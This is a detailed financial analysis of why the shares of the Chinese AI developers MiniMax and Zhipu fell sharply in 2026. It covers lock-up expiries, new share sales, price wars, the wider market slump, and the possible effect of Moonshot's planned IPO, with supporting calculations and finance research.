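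Much of the day's fall was part of a wider fall in Hong Kong technology shares. When MiniMax was down 6% that morning, the Hang Seng Tech Index was down more than 4%. Several other recently listed companies, including the sensor maker Hesai, fell by over 10%. 证券时报's *上市涨幅归“0”，MINIMAX，自高点大跌88%* (2026) attributed their falls partly to investors' declining appetite for risk and partly to the expiry of cornerstone investors' lock-ups.

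Its clearest example was Manycore Tech, a Hangzhou company that listed in April. On 19 October lock-ups ended on almost 93% of Manycore's shares. Its managers promised the next day not to sell for twelve months, but the shares kept falling and by 22 October had lost more than half their value since the start of the month. Investors in Hong Kong therefore saw that week how a sudden increase in the supply of shares can lower their price. The new supply came from Manycore's existing shareholders, though, not from a rival's IPO.

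Rumours made investors more nervous. According to one, falling prices had set off a chain of forced sales in leading AI shares, with lenders selling shares that investors had bought with borrowed money. East Money's site carried a denial the same day.

### After Moonshot's new model

Around 26 October Moonshot presented Kimi K3.1 Pro, a model with 3 trillion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. MiniMax and Zhipu shares both fell sharply afterwards, according to *KI-Markt im Umbruch* (2026), a report from the German technology news service IT-Times.

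This event links Moonshot to the two share prices more directly than any other in October, but it is hard to say how much of the link is due to the IPO. A better Kimi model can take customers from Zhipu and MiniMax even if Moonshot never lists. It can also make Moonshot's shares more attractive to the funds Moonshot was approaching, giving them a reason to save their money for the IPO. Both effects would push the two shares down on the same day.

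One way to separate them is to compare days with listing news and no new model against days with a new model and no listing news. October had one of each. Kitson, writing on the day of the listing news, mentioned no move in either share, while a sharp fall followed the model launch. This suggests that competition for customers has the stronger effect, but two days are a very small sample, and the listing news was mostly old by October while the model was new.

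By the end of the month, some investors saw falling share prices as a threat to new listings rather than a result of them. *In China, the AI bubble has already burst* (2026), a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne, reported that the STAR 50, an index of leading companies on Shanghai's STAR Market, had fallen 40% in less than four months. Traders named no single trigger but mentioned high prices, tax bills and the threat of foreign bans on Chinese equipment. They did not mention Moonshot or DeepSeek. Hong Hao, chief investment officer of Lotus Asset Management in Hong Kong, expected the slump to stop many companies from listing at all.

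If Hong was right, the fall in the shares threatened the 2027 listings, whether or not the prospect of those listings had contributed to it. Both effects can go only so far at once, because falling prices make companies more likely to postpone their IPOs, and a postponed IPO takes no money from investors. The STAR Market's slump mattered most to DeepSeek, which had chosen to list there.

### How much the two companies lost

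An October estimate put the combined fall in MiniMax's and Zhipu's market value from their highs at US$150 billion. This is plausible, but a simple calculation from their highest share prices gives considerably more.

The calculation needs each company's number of shares. Zhipu had about 446 million. National Business Daily gave MiniMax's market value on 22 June as HK$193.4 billion at a price of HK$616.50, which implies 313.6 million shares. Using the highest price each share reached during trading, and the closes on 22 October:

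MiniMax: (HK$1,330 − HK$160.70) × 313.6 million ≈ HK$367 billion

Zhipu: (HK$2,980 − HK$460.80) × 446 million ≈ HK$1,124 billion

The combined loss is about HK$1,490 billion, or roughly US$191 billion. Hong Kong's currency authority keeps the US dollar close to HK$7.80.

Financial journalists often use closing prices instead, because a high reached during the day may reflect only a few trades. Zhipu touched HK$2,980 on 22 June but closed that day at HK$2,410. MiniMax's highest close is less certain. Phoenix put its gain from the offer price to the March high at 650%, which implies a price of about HK$1,237. The shares reached HK$1,330 during trading, so Phoenix was probably using closing prices. The gap between the two prices would also explain why some reports put MiniMax's peak market value at over HK$380 billion and others at over HK$400 billion. With 313.6 million shares, the company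 would be worth HK$388 billion at HK$1,237 and HK$417 billion at HK$1,330.

With these closing prices, the combined loss drops to about US$155 billion.

The number of shares also changed, but this has little effect on the loss in market value. In July MiniMax agreed to sell about 35.6 million new shares at HK$268 each, for a total of HK$9.54 billion. The sale evidently went through, because MiniMax's market value of around HK$57 billion on 22 October implies some 353 million shares. The new shares are included in its October value but not its March value, which makes the loss about HK$6 billion smaller. Any new shares that Zhipu issued would also reduce the loss, by roughly US$0.6 billion for every 10 million shares.

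| Prices and share counts | MiniMax | Zhipu | Together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highs during trading, June share counts | HK$367 billion | HK$1,124 billion | US$191 billion |
| Closing prices, June share counts | HK$338 billion | HK$869 billion | US$155 billion |
| Closing prices, MiniMax's October share count | HK$331 billion | HK$869 billion | US$154 billion |

The choice of end date accounts for the rest. Zhipu and MiniMax together lost about US$2.5 billion of market value on 22 October. Stopping at the previous day's closes brings the total to between US$151 billion and US$152 billion, or about US$150 billion.

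The US$150 billion estimate is almost certainly based on closing prices. Measured from the highs during trading, Zhipu had lost about US$120 billion by 11 September, and MiniMax had lost more than US$40 billion by mid-July. Unless MiniMax recovered strongly between those dates, the combined loss passed US$160 billion before October, so a different date would not explain the lower estimate.

Zhipu's market value fell by HK$254 billion (US$33 billion) in the few hours between its high and its close on 22 June, which accounts for nearly all the difference between US$191 billion and US$155 billion. Zhipu's float is so small that modest sales could produce a swing of that size.

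Investors lost far less than US$150 billion in cash. Only about 11.7 million Zhipu shares could be traded freely in June, excluding the over-allotment. Even if their owners had bought them all at the June peak, they would have lost about HK$29 billion (under US$4 billion) by 22 October. The rest of the fall in Zhipu's market value was borne by founders, early backers and cornerstone investors, most of whom had paid far less for their shares and could not have sold them at the June price.

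### What was left, and what Moonshot was asking

At the close on 22 October, MiniMax was worth about US$7.3 billion and Zhipu about US$26 billion. Together they were worth roughly two-thirds of the US$50 billion at which private investors had just valued Moonshot.

Whether the two listed companies' shares had become cheap depends on the sales figure used. 虎嗅网's *MiniMax破发，中国AI追赶美国最难的一关出现了* (2026), an essay by Wang Daiming, put MiniMax at 44 times sales and Zhipu at 129 times, against 76 times for Anthropic at an assumed valuation. MiniMax's multiple is consistent with its revenue over the twelve months to June, but past revenue quickly becomes out of date for companies growing this fast. Zhipu's market value on 22 October was about 16 times the annualised revenue of US$1.6 billion it had reached by the end of August, half the multiple of 11 September.

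Moonshot's valuation had not fallen with those of MiniMax and Zhipu. Moonshot would have needed an ARR of about US$3 billion to match Zhipu's ratio of valuation to ARR, ten times the figure last reported for it in June.

The amount Moonshot hoped to raise had also grown relative to the companies already listed. If it sold US$5 billion of shares in early 2027, investors would have to provide a sum equal to more than two-thirds of MiniMax's market value.

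## How new listings can lower the price of shares already trading

An IPO can lower the share prices of a company's listed rivals for four reasons, even though the sale itself doesn't change their customers, cash or number of shares. Investors who want to own part of a Chinese model developer have another one to choose from. Funds may sell shares they already hold to pay for the new ones. Investors can compare the listed companies with the new company's IPO price. The newly listed company can also spend the money it raises on winning customers and staff from its rivals.

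### The scarcity premium

An invented example shows how a scarcity premium arises. Suppose investors want to put HK$30 billion into Chinese model developers, and they can buy only one company's 100 million shares. Their money pushes the price to HK$300, whatever the company earns. Then another developer lists and sells HK$10 billion of shares. If investors still want to put in HK$30 billion in total, only HK$20 billion is left for the first company, and its share price drops to HK$200 even though its business has not changed.

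In practice, many real investors would buy more of the older company's shares as the price fell, and some would bring extra money for the new company. How far the older company's price falls depends on how much of the money for the new shares comes from selling the old ones.

The conditions for a large premium existed in early 2026. Xiong Wei, who covers Chinese internet companies for the bank UBS, observed that investors anywhere in the world could buy very few listed developers of language models, and that the small free floats of Zhipu and MiniMax made their shares scarcer still. *From scarcity to execution*, an article by Lee published in June on the business news site Bamboo Works, reported Xiong's remark and argued that the premium was already fading because investors had begun to ask when the companies would make money. That argument came too early, at least for Zhipu, whose shares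 had nearly tripled from their recent low by 22 June.

Xiong described a scarcity of listed AI model developers and a scarcity of tradable shares. Moonshot's listing would ease only the first, by giving investors another company to buy. The number of tradable Zhipu shares grows when lock-ups end or the company sells new shares, so some of the premium could disappear even if no new competitor lists.

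MiniMax's scarcity premium may have disappeared partly in this way. In early July, with its shares down more than 70% from their high, an investor who follows Hong Kong shares said the earlier price had included too much emotion and scarcity premium (定焦One, 2026, *4100亿跌到1000亿，MiniMax怎么了？*). No rival had listed by then, but MiniMax's largest lock-up was about to end.

*港股“大模型双雄”股价下跌，稀缺性溢价正加速瓦解* (2026), an August article from the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, directly linked the premium to the expected IPOs. It argued that investors had at first concentrated their money in Zhipu and MiniMax because they had nowhere else to put it, but could now spread it across more companies. Moonshot and StepFun were preparing to list in Hong Kong, and OpenAI and Anthropic were applying to list in the United States. Zhipu's shares had fallen almost 17% by midday and MiniMax's 12%.

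But the article also reports that developers were releasing strong models almost every week, giving customers more choice. That week, Zhipu had released GLM-5.3, an improved version of GLM-5.2, when investors had hoped for a larger flagship model. The scarcity argument probably explains why the shares were priced so high better than why they fell that day.

### Selling old shares to buy new ones

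An equity fund usually keeps little cash, so to buy US$100 million of Moonshot shares, its manager has to sell US$100 million of other holdings. A manager who wants to keep the same proportion of the fund in Chinese AI will sell Zhipu or MiniMax shares before bank shares. If many managers do this in the same few weeks, other investors will buy those shares only at a lower price.

If funds are selling Zhipu shares only to raise cash, the price should recover once they have new money to invest. Under the scarcity argument, it should stay lower because investors have more choice and will pay less for Zhipu.

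Felix Wang of the research firm Hedgeye warned in June that IPOs by Moonshot and the large American developers would draw money away from MiniMax and Zhipu. Wallstreetcn's *智谱与MiniMax两级分化！市场出现AI大模型“多空配对交易”*, which relays a Bloomberg report, adds that Wang was the only analyst tracked by Bloomberg with the equivalent of a sell rating on Zhipu. Bank of America rated both shares a buy that week. Zhipu's shares rose further within days, then lost most of their value by October. The fall proved the rating right, but not necessarily the warning about IPOs, because Wang had also argued that DeepSeek's low prices would make it hard for Zhipu to keep raising its own.

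Moonshot's lower target of US$3 billion was equal to between a third and a half of the value of all the tradable shares in Zhipu and MiniMax. At the price of 22 October, Zhipu's original float and the shares released by its cornerstone investors were together worth about US$2.2 billion. Zhipu also seems to have issued new shares since June, which could add another US$2.5 billion. Huxiu had expected between 46% and 65% of MiniMax's shares, worth US$3.4 billion to US$4.7 billion, to be tradable by the end of October.

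Funds could raise part of this money by selling Alibaba or Tencent shares instead of MiniMax or Zhipu, and some buyers would bring new money. Technology IPOs in Hong Kong had already raised US$41.2 billion by mid-August, according to China Money Network, so another US$3 billion was small for the market as a whole.

### A rival's price as a yardstick

Investors find it hard to value a company that loses money and grows several-fold in a year, so they look at what others pay for similar companies. In July 虎嗅 wrote that a DeepSeek listing would give the stock market another company to use in valuing Chinese model developers. The comparison can raise or lower Zhipu's price, depending on whether the new company is more expensive or cheaper.

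The table compares Moonshot's private valuation with the two companies' market values in October, using the latest revenue figure for each.

| | Value | Annualised revenue | Value ÷ revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | US$50 billion (private round, reported 7 October) | US$300 million ARR (mid-June) | 167 |
| Zhipu | US$26–29 billion (22 October) | US$1.6 billion (end of August) | 16–18 |
| MiniMax | US$7.3 billion (22 October) | US$233 million (first-half revenue, doubled) | 31 |

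Zhipu's lower value is based on its June share count. The higher one uses 虎嗅网's figure of HK$224.7 billion, which implies about 42 million more shares. MiniMax's multiple is probably too high, because its sales were rising quickly and doubling its first-half revenue understates what it was earning by October. Moonshot's is almost certainly too high as well, because its ARR figure predates Kimi K3.

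Even so, the gap between the two multiples is very wide. At Moonshot's multiple, Zhipu would have been worth about US$267 billion, roughly ten times its value in October, and at Zhipu's multiple, Moonshot would have been worth about US$5 billion. If K3 had since raised Moonshot's ARR to US$1 billion, Moonshot would still be valued at 50 times its ARR, about three times Zhipu's multiple.

An IPO at US$50 billion was therefore more likely to make Zhipu look cheap than expensive in October. In June, the same comparison would probably have made Zhipu look expensive. At its high, Zhipu was worth about US$170 billion, nearly 700 times its cloud business's ARR in March, while Moonshot's valuation in May was 67 times its ARR in mid-June. Zhipu was growing fast, but even if its ARR had tripled between March and June, its multiple would still have been more than three times Moonshot's.

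Ordinary investors could not act on this fully, because they could not buy Moonshot shares at the private price. A listing would let them buy shares, so an investor who expected one within a year had good reason to wait rather than buy Zhipu at a valuation of US$170 billion. This is the most convincing explanation of how the expected IPOs could have hurt Zhipu's shares in the summer. It became much weaker as Zhipu's price fell and Moonshot's rose.

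Multiples of revenue don't account for how much a company keeps from each sale. 虎嗅网 cites Rhodium Group, a research firm, which estimates gross margins of 65% for Anthropic, 26% for Zhipu and 18% for MiniMax. Moonshot's prospectus would show its own margin. If it were 50%, investors could reasonably pay more for Moonshot's revenue than for Zhipu's, and Moonshot's high price would be weaker evidence of Zhipu's value. A margin near 20% would suggest that Chinese developers in general have low margins.

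### What a rival can do with the money

An IPO can also hurt listed companies by giving a competitor money to win their customers. Moonshot could use the proceeds to charge less for its models, buy more computing power or hire researchers from Zhipu and MiniMax. Investors would then expect lower profits from the two companies and pay less for their shares, even if nobody sold shares to buy Moonshot's.

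DeepSeek showed in April how much a rival's prices can affect MiniMax and Zhipu shares. Both fell more than 9% on 24 April, the day DeepSeek released V4 Preview. A few days later it cut the price of V4-Pro by 75% for a limited time, and cut the price of input already stored on its servers to a tenth of what it had been. On the next trading day MiniMax's shares fell more than 14% at one point, according to 虎嗅.

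But DeepSeek did this before any outside investor had given it money. By mid-August, it had raised US$7.4 billion, and Yicai reported that the peak-hour price of V4-Pro had risen from 6 yuan to 27 yuan per million output tokens. So the one Chinese developer that had just raised a very large sum did not, at least at first, use it to make its models cheaper.

Moonshot is more likely to threaten Zhipu by buying computing power. Moonshot turned away customers after K3's launch, and some of them presumably went elsewhere. With another US$3 billion of computing power, it could serve such customers.

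### Why prices can move before the listing

Moonshot cannot spend the IPO money until it has sold the shares. The other three effects can begin much earlier, because investors act on what they expect.

Suppose a share trades at HK$500 and investors agree that a rival's IPO in five months would lower the share's price to HK$400. If they put the chance of the IPO at 50%, the expected price in five months is HK$450, and anyone who buys at HK$500 today should expect to lose HK$50. The price will therefore fall towards HK$450 now. If regulators then approve the IPO and the chance rises to 80%, the price will fall towards HK$420 before the rival has sold any shares, leaving only the last HK$20 of the fall for the day of the listing.

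Funds can also sell existing holdings before the new shares list. A manager who expects others to sell Zhipu in the week of Moonshot's IPO would rather sell a month earlier, at a better price. Funds that save cash for the IPO have a similar effect, because they stop buying. Investors can compare valuations before an official offer price is set, since the press has already reported what private investors were paying for Moonshot.

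Some of the fall may come late. Investors who want to profit from an expected fall usually borrow shares, sell them and hope to buy them back more cheaply. They can lose a lot if the IPO never happens. Braun and Larrain (2009), in *Do IPOs Affect the Prices of Other Stocks?*, give this risk as a reason why prices may not adjust until the listing, and count 885 IPOs withdrawn in the United States between 1998 and 2006. Zhipu's small float made this bet even harder because there were few shares to borrow. Wallstreetcn noted that MiniMax's shares would become easier and cheaper to borrow after July.

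### What finance research has found

Most IPOs have no measurable effect on rivals. Akhigbe, Borde and Whyte (2003) examined more than 2,000 IPOs between 1989 and 2000 and found no evidence of one. Hsu, Reed and Rocholl (2010) focused on large IPOs and allowed for investors reacting before the listing date. They found that listed competitors' shares fell around the time of an IPO and that the competitors' business results worsened afterwards. When a company withdrew its IPO, its competitors' shares rose. Packer and Spiegel (2020) summarise both studies in *Competitive effects of IPOs*.

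Moonshot's IPO resembles those in the later study much more than it resembles the average IPO of the 1990s. Hsu, Reed and Rocholl also found that competitors suffered more if they had a lot of debt and did little research, so Zhipu's heavy research spending should make it one of the less vulnerable companies.

Braun and Larrain tested whether shares fall more when they are closer substitutes for the new ones. They studied 254 IPOs in 22 emerging markets between 1989 and 2002, each worth more than US$20 million and the only one of that size in its country that month. They grouped the other shares in each country into up to 17 industries and ranked the industries by how closely their returns tend to move with those of the new company's industry. They used American share prices for the ranking so that local events would not distort it.

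In the month of the IPO, shares in the industries closest to the newly listed company returned 0.66 percentage points less than shares in the most distant ones. In the month before, the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. In the month after, the difference was zero, so the shares that had fallen did not recover. That fits a lasting loss of scarcity better than funds selling to raise cash. The effect was larger for bigger IPOs and in countries less open to foreign investors.

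The average IPO in this sample raised US$98 million, or 0.25% of the value of the country's stock market. Moonshot's IPO would be far larger relative to the two listed developers, and its shares would be a far closer substitute for theirs. But Hong Kong is very open to foreign investors, which should make the effect smaller. DeepSeek's plan to list in Shanghai, where most investors are from the mainland, fits the study's conditions better, but MiniMax and Zhipu did not yet have shares there.

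The timing is also evidence against prices falling months before an IPO. However, Braun and Larrain had no record of when companies announced their plans, so they could not check how prices moved on the days investors first heard of an IPO.

Packer and Spiegel used China's IPO suspensions to study IPOs that had not yet happened. China's securities regulator has several times suspended all IPOs with little warning. When it did so in 2008, 2012 and 2015, 158 companies had approval and were waiting to list. If investors had already marked down other shares because of these IPOs, the shares most exposed to them should have done better on news of the suspensions.

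Packer and Spiegel found that when China suspended IPOs, the shares most exposed to the waiting IPOs gained more. They studied 6,045 one-day returns of companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. Because the average share rose 4.5% after the 2008 announcement but fell 5.3% after the one in 2015, they compared companies within each suspension. They estimated that shares gained about 0.24 percentage points more for each standard deviation increase (roughly 1.2 percentage points) in the size of the waiting IPOs relative to their industry's market value. Shares whose returns moved more closely with those of the waiting companies' industries also gained more, by 0.43 percentage points per standard deviation.

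Packer and Spiegel's study is the best evidence that an expected listing can lower prices in China, and it is also relevant to MiniMax and Zhipu because it found that weaker companies were more sensitive. The 0.24 figure applies to a company with a profit margin of zero, and the study's coefficients imply that the gain disappears at a margin of about 12%. However, MiniMax and Zhipu were making heavy losses, which puts them outside the range of companies studied. The waiting IPOs were also much more certain than Moonshot's. A Chinese company with approval normally listed about three months later, while Moonshot did not yet have approval in October.

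The estimate allows a rough calculation. Moonshot's US$3 billion target was about 9% of the combined market value of MiniMax and Zhipu on 22 October. For a company without profits, the study implies a change of about 0.21% for each percentage point:

9 × 0.21% ≈ 1.9%

A target of US$5 billion gives an estimated fall of about 3%. The real effect could be larger, because the suspensions only delayed IPOs and because the shares of two companies that lose so much money may react more strongly. It could also be much smaller, because the calculation treats MiniMax and Zhipu as the whole industry. Including Alibaba, which also develops models, would bring the result close to zero. Even ten times the estimate would be a fall of about 20%, much less than the 85% or so that both shares had lost.

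Shares can fall after a rival's IPO for reasons other than the IPO. Companies prefer to list when investors are paying high prices for shares in their industry, and high prices often fall later even without a new listing. In *Why Does an IPO Affect Rival Firms?*, Spiegel and Tookes (2020) modelled how companies in an industry compete over time and concluded that most of the change in rivals' performance after an IPO came from industry trends that had also led to the IPO, although some newcomers did gain at their rivals' expense. Moonshot's plans fit this pattern, because rapid progress in Chinese models gave it a reason to raise money in 2026 and also gave Zhipu's customers more alternatives.

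### How a rival's IPO can help

In the invented example, the older company's price fell because investors kept their total spending at HK$30 billion. If the newcomer attracts enough attention to raise that total to HK$40 billion, the older company's price stays at HK$300, and it rises if the total goes higher. A large foreign fund, for example, may not bother to study an industry with two listed companies, one of which has hardly any tradable shares. With four or five companies to choose from, it might hire an analyst and buy shares in several, which would raise the total.

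Having a close substitute on the same exchange did not stop Zhipu's shares from rising. MiniMax listed one day after Zhipu, which doubled the number of listed model developers, and both shares kept rising until March. Investors had known about both IPOs beforehand, so this is not a clean test of how a new listing affects existing shares.

Wang Yajun of Goldman Sachs made a similar case for the whole market in July. Yicai quoted Wang as saying that the shares in Hong Kong that performed best and raised the most money were all connected with AI. Goldman Sachs was reportedly one of the banks working on Moonshot's IPO, so it had an interest in that view. But the research does not contradict it. The average return in the month of an IPO was −0.30% in Braun and Larrain's sample, which is too close to zero to show that new listings lower prices in general.

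The effect on Zhipu and MiniMax would depend largely on how well Moonshot's IPO went. If investors valued Moonshot at US$50 billion and its shares then rose, Zhipu would look cheap at about a tenth of Moonshot's multiple. If weak demand forced Moonshot to accept a much lower valuation, its IPO would draw less money out of other shares, but investors would compare those shares with the lower valuation.

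## Other causes of the fall and how they compare

MiniMax shares fell most in early June, after the company launched a model and then cut its price, and in the second week of July, when a lock-up ended and the company sold new shares. Zhipu's fall is harder to link to particular dates. Its shares dropped sharply several times from late June onwards, while competitors released better models and Chinese technology shares also fell. Both stocks dropped sharply on 17 and 20 July, when investors were reading about DeepSeek's and Moonshot's plans to list, but Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 on 16 July may also have contributed.

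MiniMax's fall divides into stages. The first price in the table is a high during trading and the others are closing prices.

| 2026 | MiniMax share price (HK$) | Change | Main events |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18 March to 29 May | 1,330 to 841 | −37% | DeepSeek's April price cuts |
| 29 May to 12 June | 841 to 396 | −53% | M3 launch and price cut, Shanghai plan |
| 12 to 22 June | 396 to 617 | +56% | Both shares rally |
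| 22 June to 8 July | 617 to 363 | −41% | Lock-up expiry approaches |
| 8 to 13 July | 363 to 223 | −39% | Lock-up ends, company sells new shares |
| 13 July to 22 October | 223 to 161 | −28% | Rivals' listing plans, more price cuts, falling market |

### The July lock-ups

On 9 July holders of nearly half of MiniMax's shares became free to sell them. 财新网's *逾48%股本解禁流通 MiniMax解禁首日股价下跌18%* (2026) gives the figure as 153 million shares, over 48% of the company, while 定焦One and several others give about 45%. Some Zhipu shares had also become free to sell a day earlier, on a much smaller scale.

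| | MiniMax, 9 July | Zhipu, 8 July |
|---|---|---|
| Tradable shares before | about 17 million | about 12 million |
| Shares freed | 146 to 153 million | about 26 million |
| Increase in tradable shares | nearly tenfold | about threefold |
| Share price that day | −18% | +13% |

The increase in supply doesn't fully explain MiniMax's fall, since Zhipu's tradable shares tripled without a similar drop. The difference seems to be who owned the freed shares. *MiniMax解禁首日大跌20%，市值跌破千亿港元* (第一财经, the Chinese-language edition of Yicai, 2026) notes that the largest holder released at Zhipu was a state-backed cornerstone investor, and that institutions with nearly 70% of the freed cornerstone shares had said they would keep them. At MiniMax, financial investors held more than a third. These funds must eventually return money to their backers, and many had bought early at a fraction of the July price.

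Over 80% of MiniMax's early shareholders and cornerstone investors had also said they would keep their shares, according to *AI大模型龙头公司，解禁当日宽幅震荡，一度跌超20%* (2026), a report in the Chinese fund-industry newspaper 中国基金报. Most of them probably did, at least on the day the lock-up ended. Turnover had reached nearly HK$5 billion by mid-afternoon, or between 13 and 18 million shares at the day's prices. Even if newly freed holders had made every sale, they would have sold at most about an eighth of their unlocked shares by then. The price fell mainly because buyers expected more selling later.

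The 18% fall also slightly overstates MiniMax's loss, because the shares had risen nearly 12% the day before. Over the two days, they fell about 8%.

The lock-up expiry date had been known since January, which gave investors a reason to sell in advance. 第一财经's *港股“AI双雄”剧烈震荡，解禁期大考在即* (2026) reported on 10 June that HSBC expected 65% of MiniMax's shares to reach the market in July, considerably more than did. The article also cites the broker Huatai's counterargument that as more shares become tradable, a company's weight in the Hang Seng Tech Index rises and funds that track the index have to buy.

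MiniMax lost 39% in three trading days, much more than Hong Kong shares usually lose after a lock-up expires. Between 2022 and 2025, technology shares fell on average by about 4% in the three months after expiry and about 7% in six months, according to figures quoted in a 定焦One article. That average may be a poor guide to MiniMax, because its shares were still trading at more than twice their offer price and its early holders had large profits to protect. Li Zeming, an investment manager interviewed in the same article two days before the expiry, thought a 50% fall would be normal.

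A further 18.65% of MiniMax's shares, about 60 million, were due to become tradable around 9 October. According to 东方财富网's *港股大模型股下跌 智谱MINIMAX跌超10%* (2026), MiniMax and Zhipu both fell more than 10% during trading on 15 October. Zhipu had no large lock-up expiry until late January, so the effect of MiniMax's expiry is hard to see.

That January expiry deserves more attention than it got in the October coverage. HSBC estimated that it covers about 40% of Zhipu's shares, or roughly 178 million. At the closing price on 22 October, those shares were worth about HK$82 billion (US$10.5 billion), two to three and a half times what Moonshot hoped to raise. The holders will not sell everything at once, while Moonshot has to find buyers for all the shares in its IPO. Still, an investor who sold Zhipu in October because too many shares were coming onto the market in early 2027 had at least as much reason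 to worry about Zhipu's shares as about Moonshot's.

### New shares from the two companies

Just after the lock-up ended, MiniMax announced that it would raise about HK$16 billion, 虎嗅 reported. It would raise HK$9.54 billion by placing new shares at HK$268 each, and the remaining HK$6.5 billion or so through convertible bonds, which are loans that the lender can later exchange for shares at an agreed price.

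Selling new shares leaves existing holders with a smaller part of the company, but the company also receives cash. At the close on 9 July, MiniMax was worth about HK$93.3 billion. Adding the money from the placement and dividing by the larger number of shares gives:

(HK$93.3 billion + HK$9.5 billion) ÷ (313.6 million + 35.6 million) ≈ HK$294

That is only 1% below the closing price of HK$297.40. The shares fell almost 10% on 10 July, to about the placement price, and another 17% on 13 July. Dilution in the strict sense therefore explains very little of the fall.

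The sale could have hurt the price in other ways. Buyers of convertible bonds often sell the company's shares short to protect themselves, which adds to the selling. Issuing shares after an 80% fall also suggests to investors that the company needs the money or does not expect a better price soon. MiniMax was raising about twice the US$1.05 billion in cash it held at the end of 2025. On the day of the announcement, its founder, Yan Junjie, told staff that he would take no salary until the company achieved artificial general intelligence and would give them 4% of the company from his own shares, but the price still fell.

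虎嗅 attributes the July slump to both the lock-up and the share sale. The two came too close together for their effects to be separated, and falling chip shares were a third influence on 13 July. *China's Zhipu AI defies market slump with pursuit of AGI over quick profits* (Jiang, 2026) reported losses that day across Chinese chip designers and the companies that supply chipmakers.

The plans to list in Shanghai meant more new shares. On 29 May, MiniMax hired CITIC Securities to prepare it for a STAR Market listing, according to Caixin's *MiniMax Eyes Shanghai Listing as China AI Firms Chase Capital* (2026), and Zhipu announced its own plan on 1 June. Zhipu wanted to raise 15 billion yuan (about HK$17 billion), according to Caixin. That was 2% of its market value at the end of May, far too little to explain the 45% fall in its shares over the next two weeks. By 22 October, the fall in the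 shares had made the plan a more serious burden, as the same sum was about 8% of Zhipu's market value.

MiniMax's July fundraising and Zhipu's Shanghai plan total about HK$33 billion (US$4.2 billion), near the middle of the US$3 billion to US$5 billion range reported for Moonshot. If investors had limited money for Chinese model developers, the two listed companies were together seeking about as much of it as Moonshot.

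### The price war

MiniMax was once the cheap option. Its M2.5 model reached the top of OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models from many companies, with 3.07 trillion tokens in a week. After DeepSeek cut its prices in April, low prices no longer set MiniMax apart. By the end of May, its newer M2.7 ranked 18th with 526 billion tokens, behind models from DeepSeek and Moonshot.

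M3 was supposed to win those developers back. The shares opened higher on 1 June, the day of its launch, but closed down more than 15%. Some of the fall may have been a response to the Shanghai plan, which MiniMax had announced the previous evening. But users were also angry that MiniMax had changed its subscriptions to charge for tokens used instead of the number of requests, which some subscribers discovered only when they logged in. The company apologised and gave them extra usage. On 8 June it made its seven-day, 50% launch discount permanent.

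JPMorgan then downgraded the shares from overweight to neutral and cut its target price from HK$1,100 to HK$400. Its analysts said MiniMax had not, since M2, produced a model that led the Chinese field and was still catching up. Independent tests by Artificial Analysis supported this view, ranking M3 ninth among the main models, although MiniMax reported a better result than GPT-5.5 on a programming benchmark. The downgrade is limited evidence about what caused the fall, because the shares were already falling fast and analysts often lower their targets to follow the price.

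Li told 定焦One that Hong Kong investors value model developers almost entirely by the ratio of market value to sales, so a large price cut by one company lowers the whole group's share prices. MiniMax traded at 44 times sales in October. At that multiple, each US$1 million that investors take off their forecast of its annual revenue lowers its market value by US$44 million.

Lower prices can also bring in customers, and they seem to have done so for MiniMax. In mid-July, *Markets may have just experienced their second DeepSeek shock* (Gordon, 2026) listed MiniMax among the companies behind OpenRouter's five most-used models. MiniMax had regained its popularity with developers in the same weeks that its shares lost most of their remaining value.

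The price war continued after early July, when Goldman Sachs thought it was ending because DeepSeek had announced higher prices for peak hours. On 26 August Zhipu, which had raised its prices during the spring, released GLM-5.3-Flash at a tenth of the price of its flagship, GLM-5.3. On 23 September OpenAI launched GPT-6 and permanently halved its API prices. East Money gives the price of the Luna version as US$0.10 per million input tokens. The new Flash models from Zhipu and MiniMax cost about US$0.12 and US$0.15, so the two Chinese developers no longer charged less than even an American company, at least for input.

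OpenAI's cut was probably worse for MiniMax than for Zhipu, because MiniMax makes most of its sales abroad. Most companies in China can use only Chinese models, so Zhipu's customers there could not easily switch. However, the cut came between 11 September and 22 October, when the expected listings are most likely to have affected Zhipu.

### What the first-half results showed

Both companies kept growing despite the price war. MiniMax's revenue from business customers rose about eightfold in the first half of 2026, to US$73.9 million, and made up 63% of its total revenue, according to 虎嗅网. Revenue from its consumer apps doubled to US$42.6 million.

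This should have been very good for profits. In the first nine months of 2025, MiniMax kept about 70% of its business revenue after direct costs, but only 4.7% of what its consumer apps brought in. As business sales took over, the overall gross margin should have climbed steeply. It fell instead, from 29.7% in the last quarter of 2025 to 17.9%. If the consumer apps still had a margin of 4.7%, the margin on business sales must have been:

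(17.9% − 36.6% × 4.7%) ÷ 63.4% ≈ 26%

So MiniMax was probably keeping about a quarter of each dollar from business customers, when a year earlier it had kept more than two-thirds.

虎嗅网 names the price war as one of the main reasons. But Zhipu's margin had also roughly halved even though it had raised its prices, so higher computing costs must explain much of its decline. They probably played a part at MiniMax too. This is arguably worse news for investors than a price war, because competitors may stop cutting prices, but a developer short of computing power has to keep paying for it.

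Gross profit did improve at both companies. MiniMax's was about US$21 million for the half-year, slightly more than in the whole of 2025. Zhipu's, calculated the same way, was more than two and a half times that of a year earlier. But neither company's gross profit came close to covering its research costs, and neither was enough to support its spring valuation.

Those valuations were high relative to revenue. Rhodium Group estimates, according to 虎嗅网, that seven Chinese developers, including Alibaba, ByteDance, DeepSeek, MiniMax and Zhipu, had a combined ARR of about US$10.7 billion from their models between March and August, compared with more than US$100 billion for OpenAI and Anthropic together. At its June high, Zhipu alone was worth about 16 times the seven developers' combined ARR.

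In the 虎嗅网 essay, Wang Daiming attributes the gap to differences between the developers' customers. American developers sell to software and financial companies, where AI speeds up the core business. Most Chinese companies are in manufacturing, wholesale and similar trades, where AI helps mainly with office work and buyers are price-sensitive. Wang admits that the profit figures behind this argument are old, and one set dates from 2020. The argument also fits Zhipu better than MiniMax, which earned 73% of its 2025 revenue outside mainland China and still had the lower margin.

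### The fall in the wider market

Chinese technology shares fell too, though much less. By 12 June the Hang Seng Tech Index had lost 8.4% in a month, according to Caixin's *AI Stocks Zhipu, MiniMax Slide as Lock-Up Expirations Near* (2026). MiniMax and Zhipu had lost about half their value in two weeks.

The fall in the STAR 50 index is a more plausible cause. The index lost 40% in less than four months, almost the same period as Zhipu's fall from its June high. If Zhipu had fallen only as much as the index, a holding worth HK$100 in June would have been worth HK$60 in late October. It was worth about HK$15, or 75% less. The market's fall can therefore explain an important part of Zhipu's loss, but most of the loss needs another cause.

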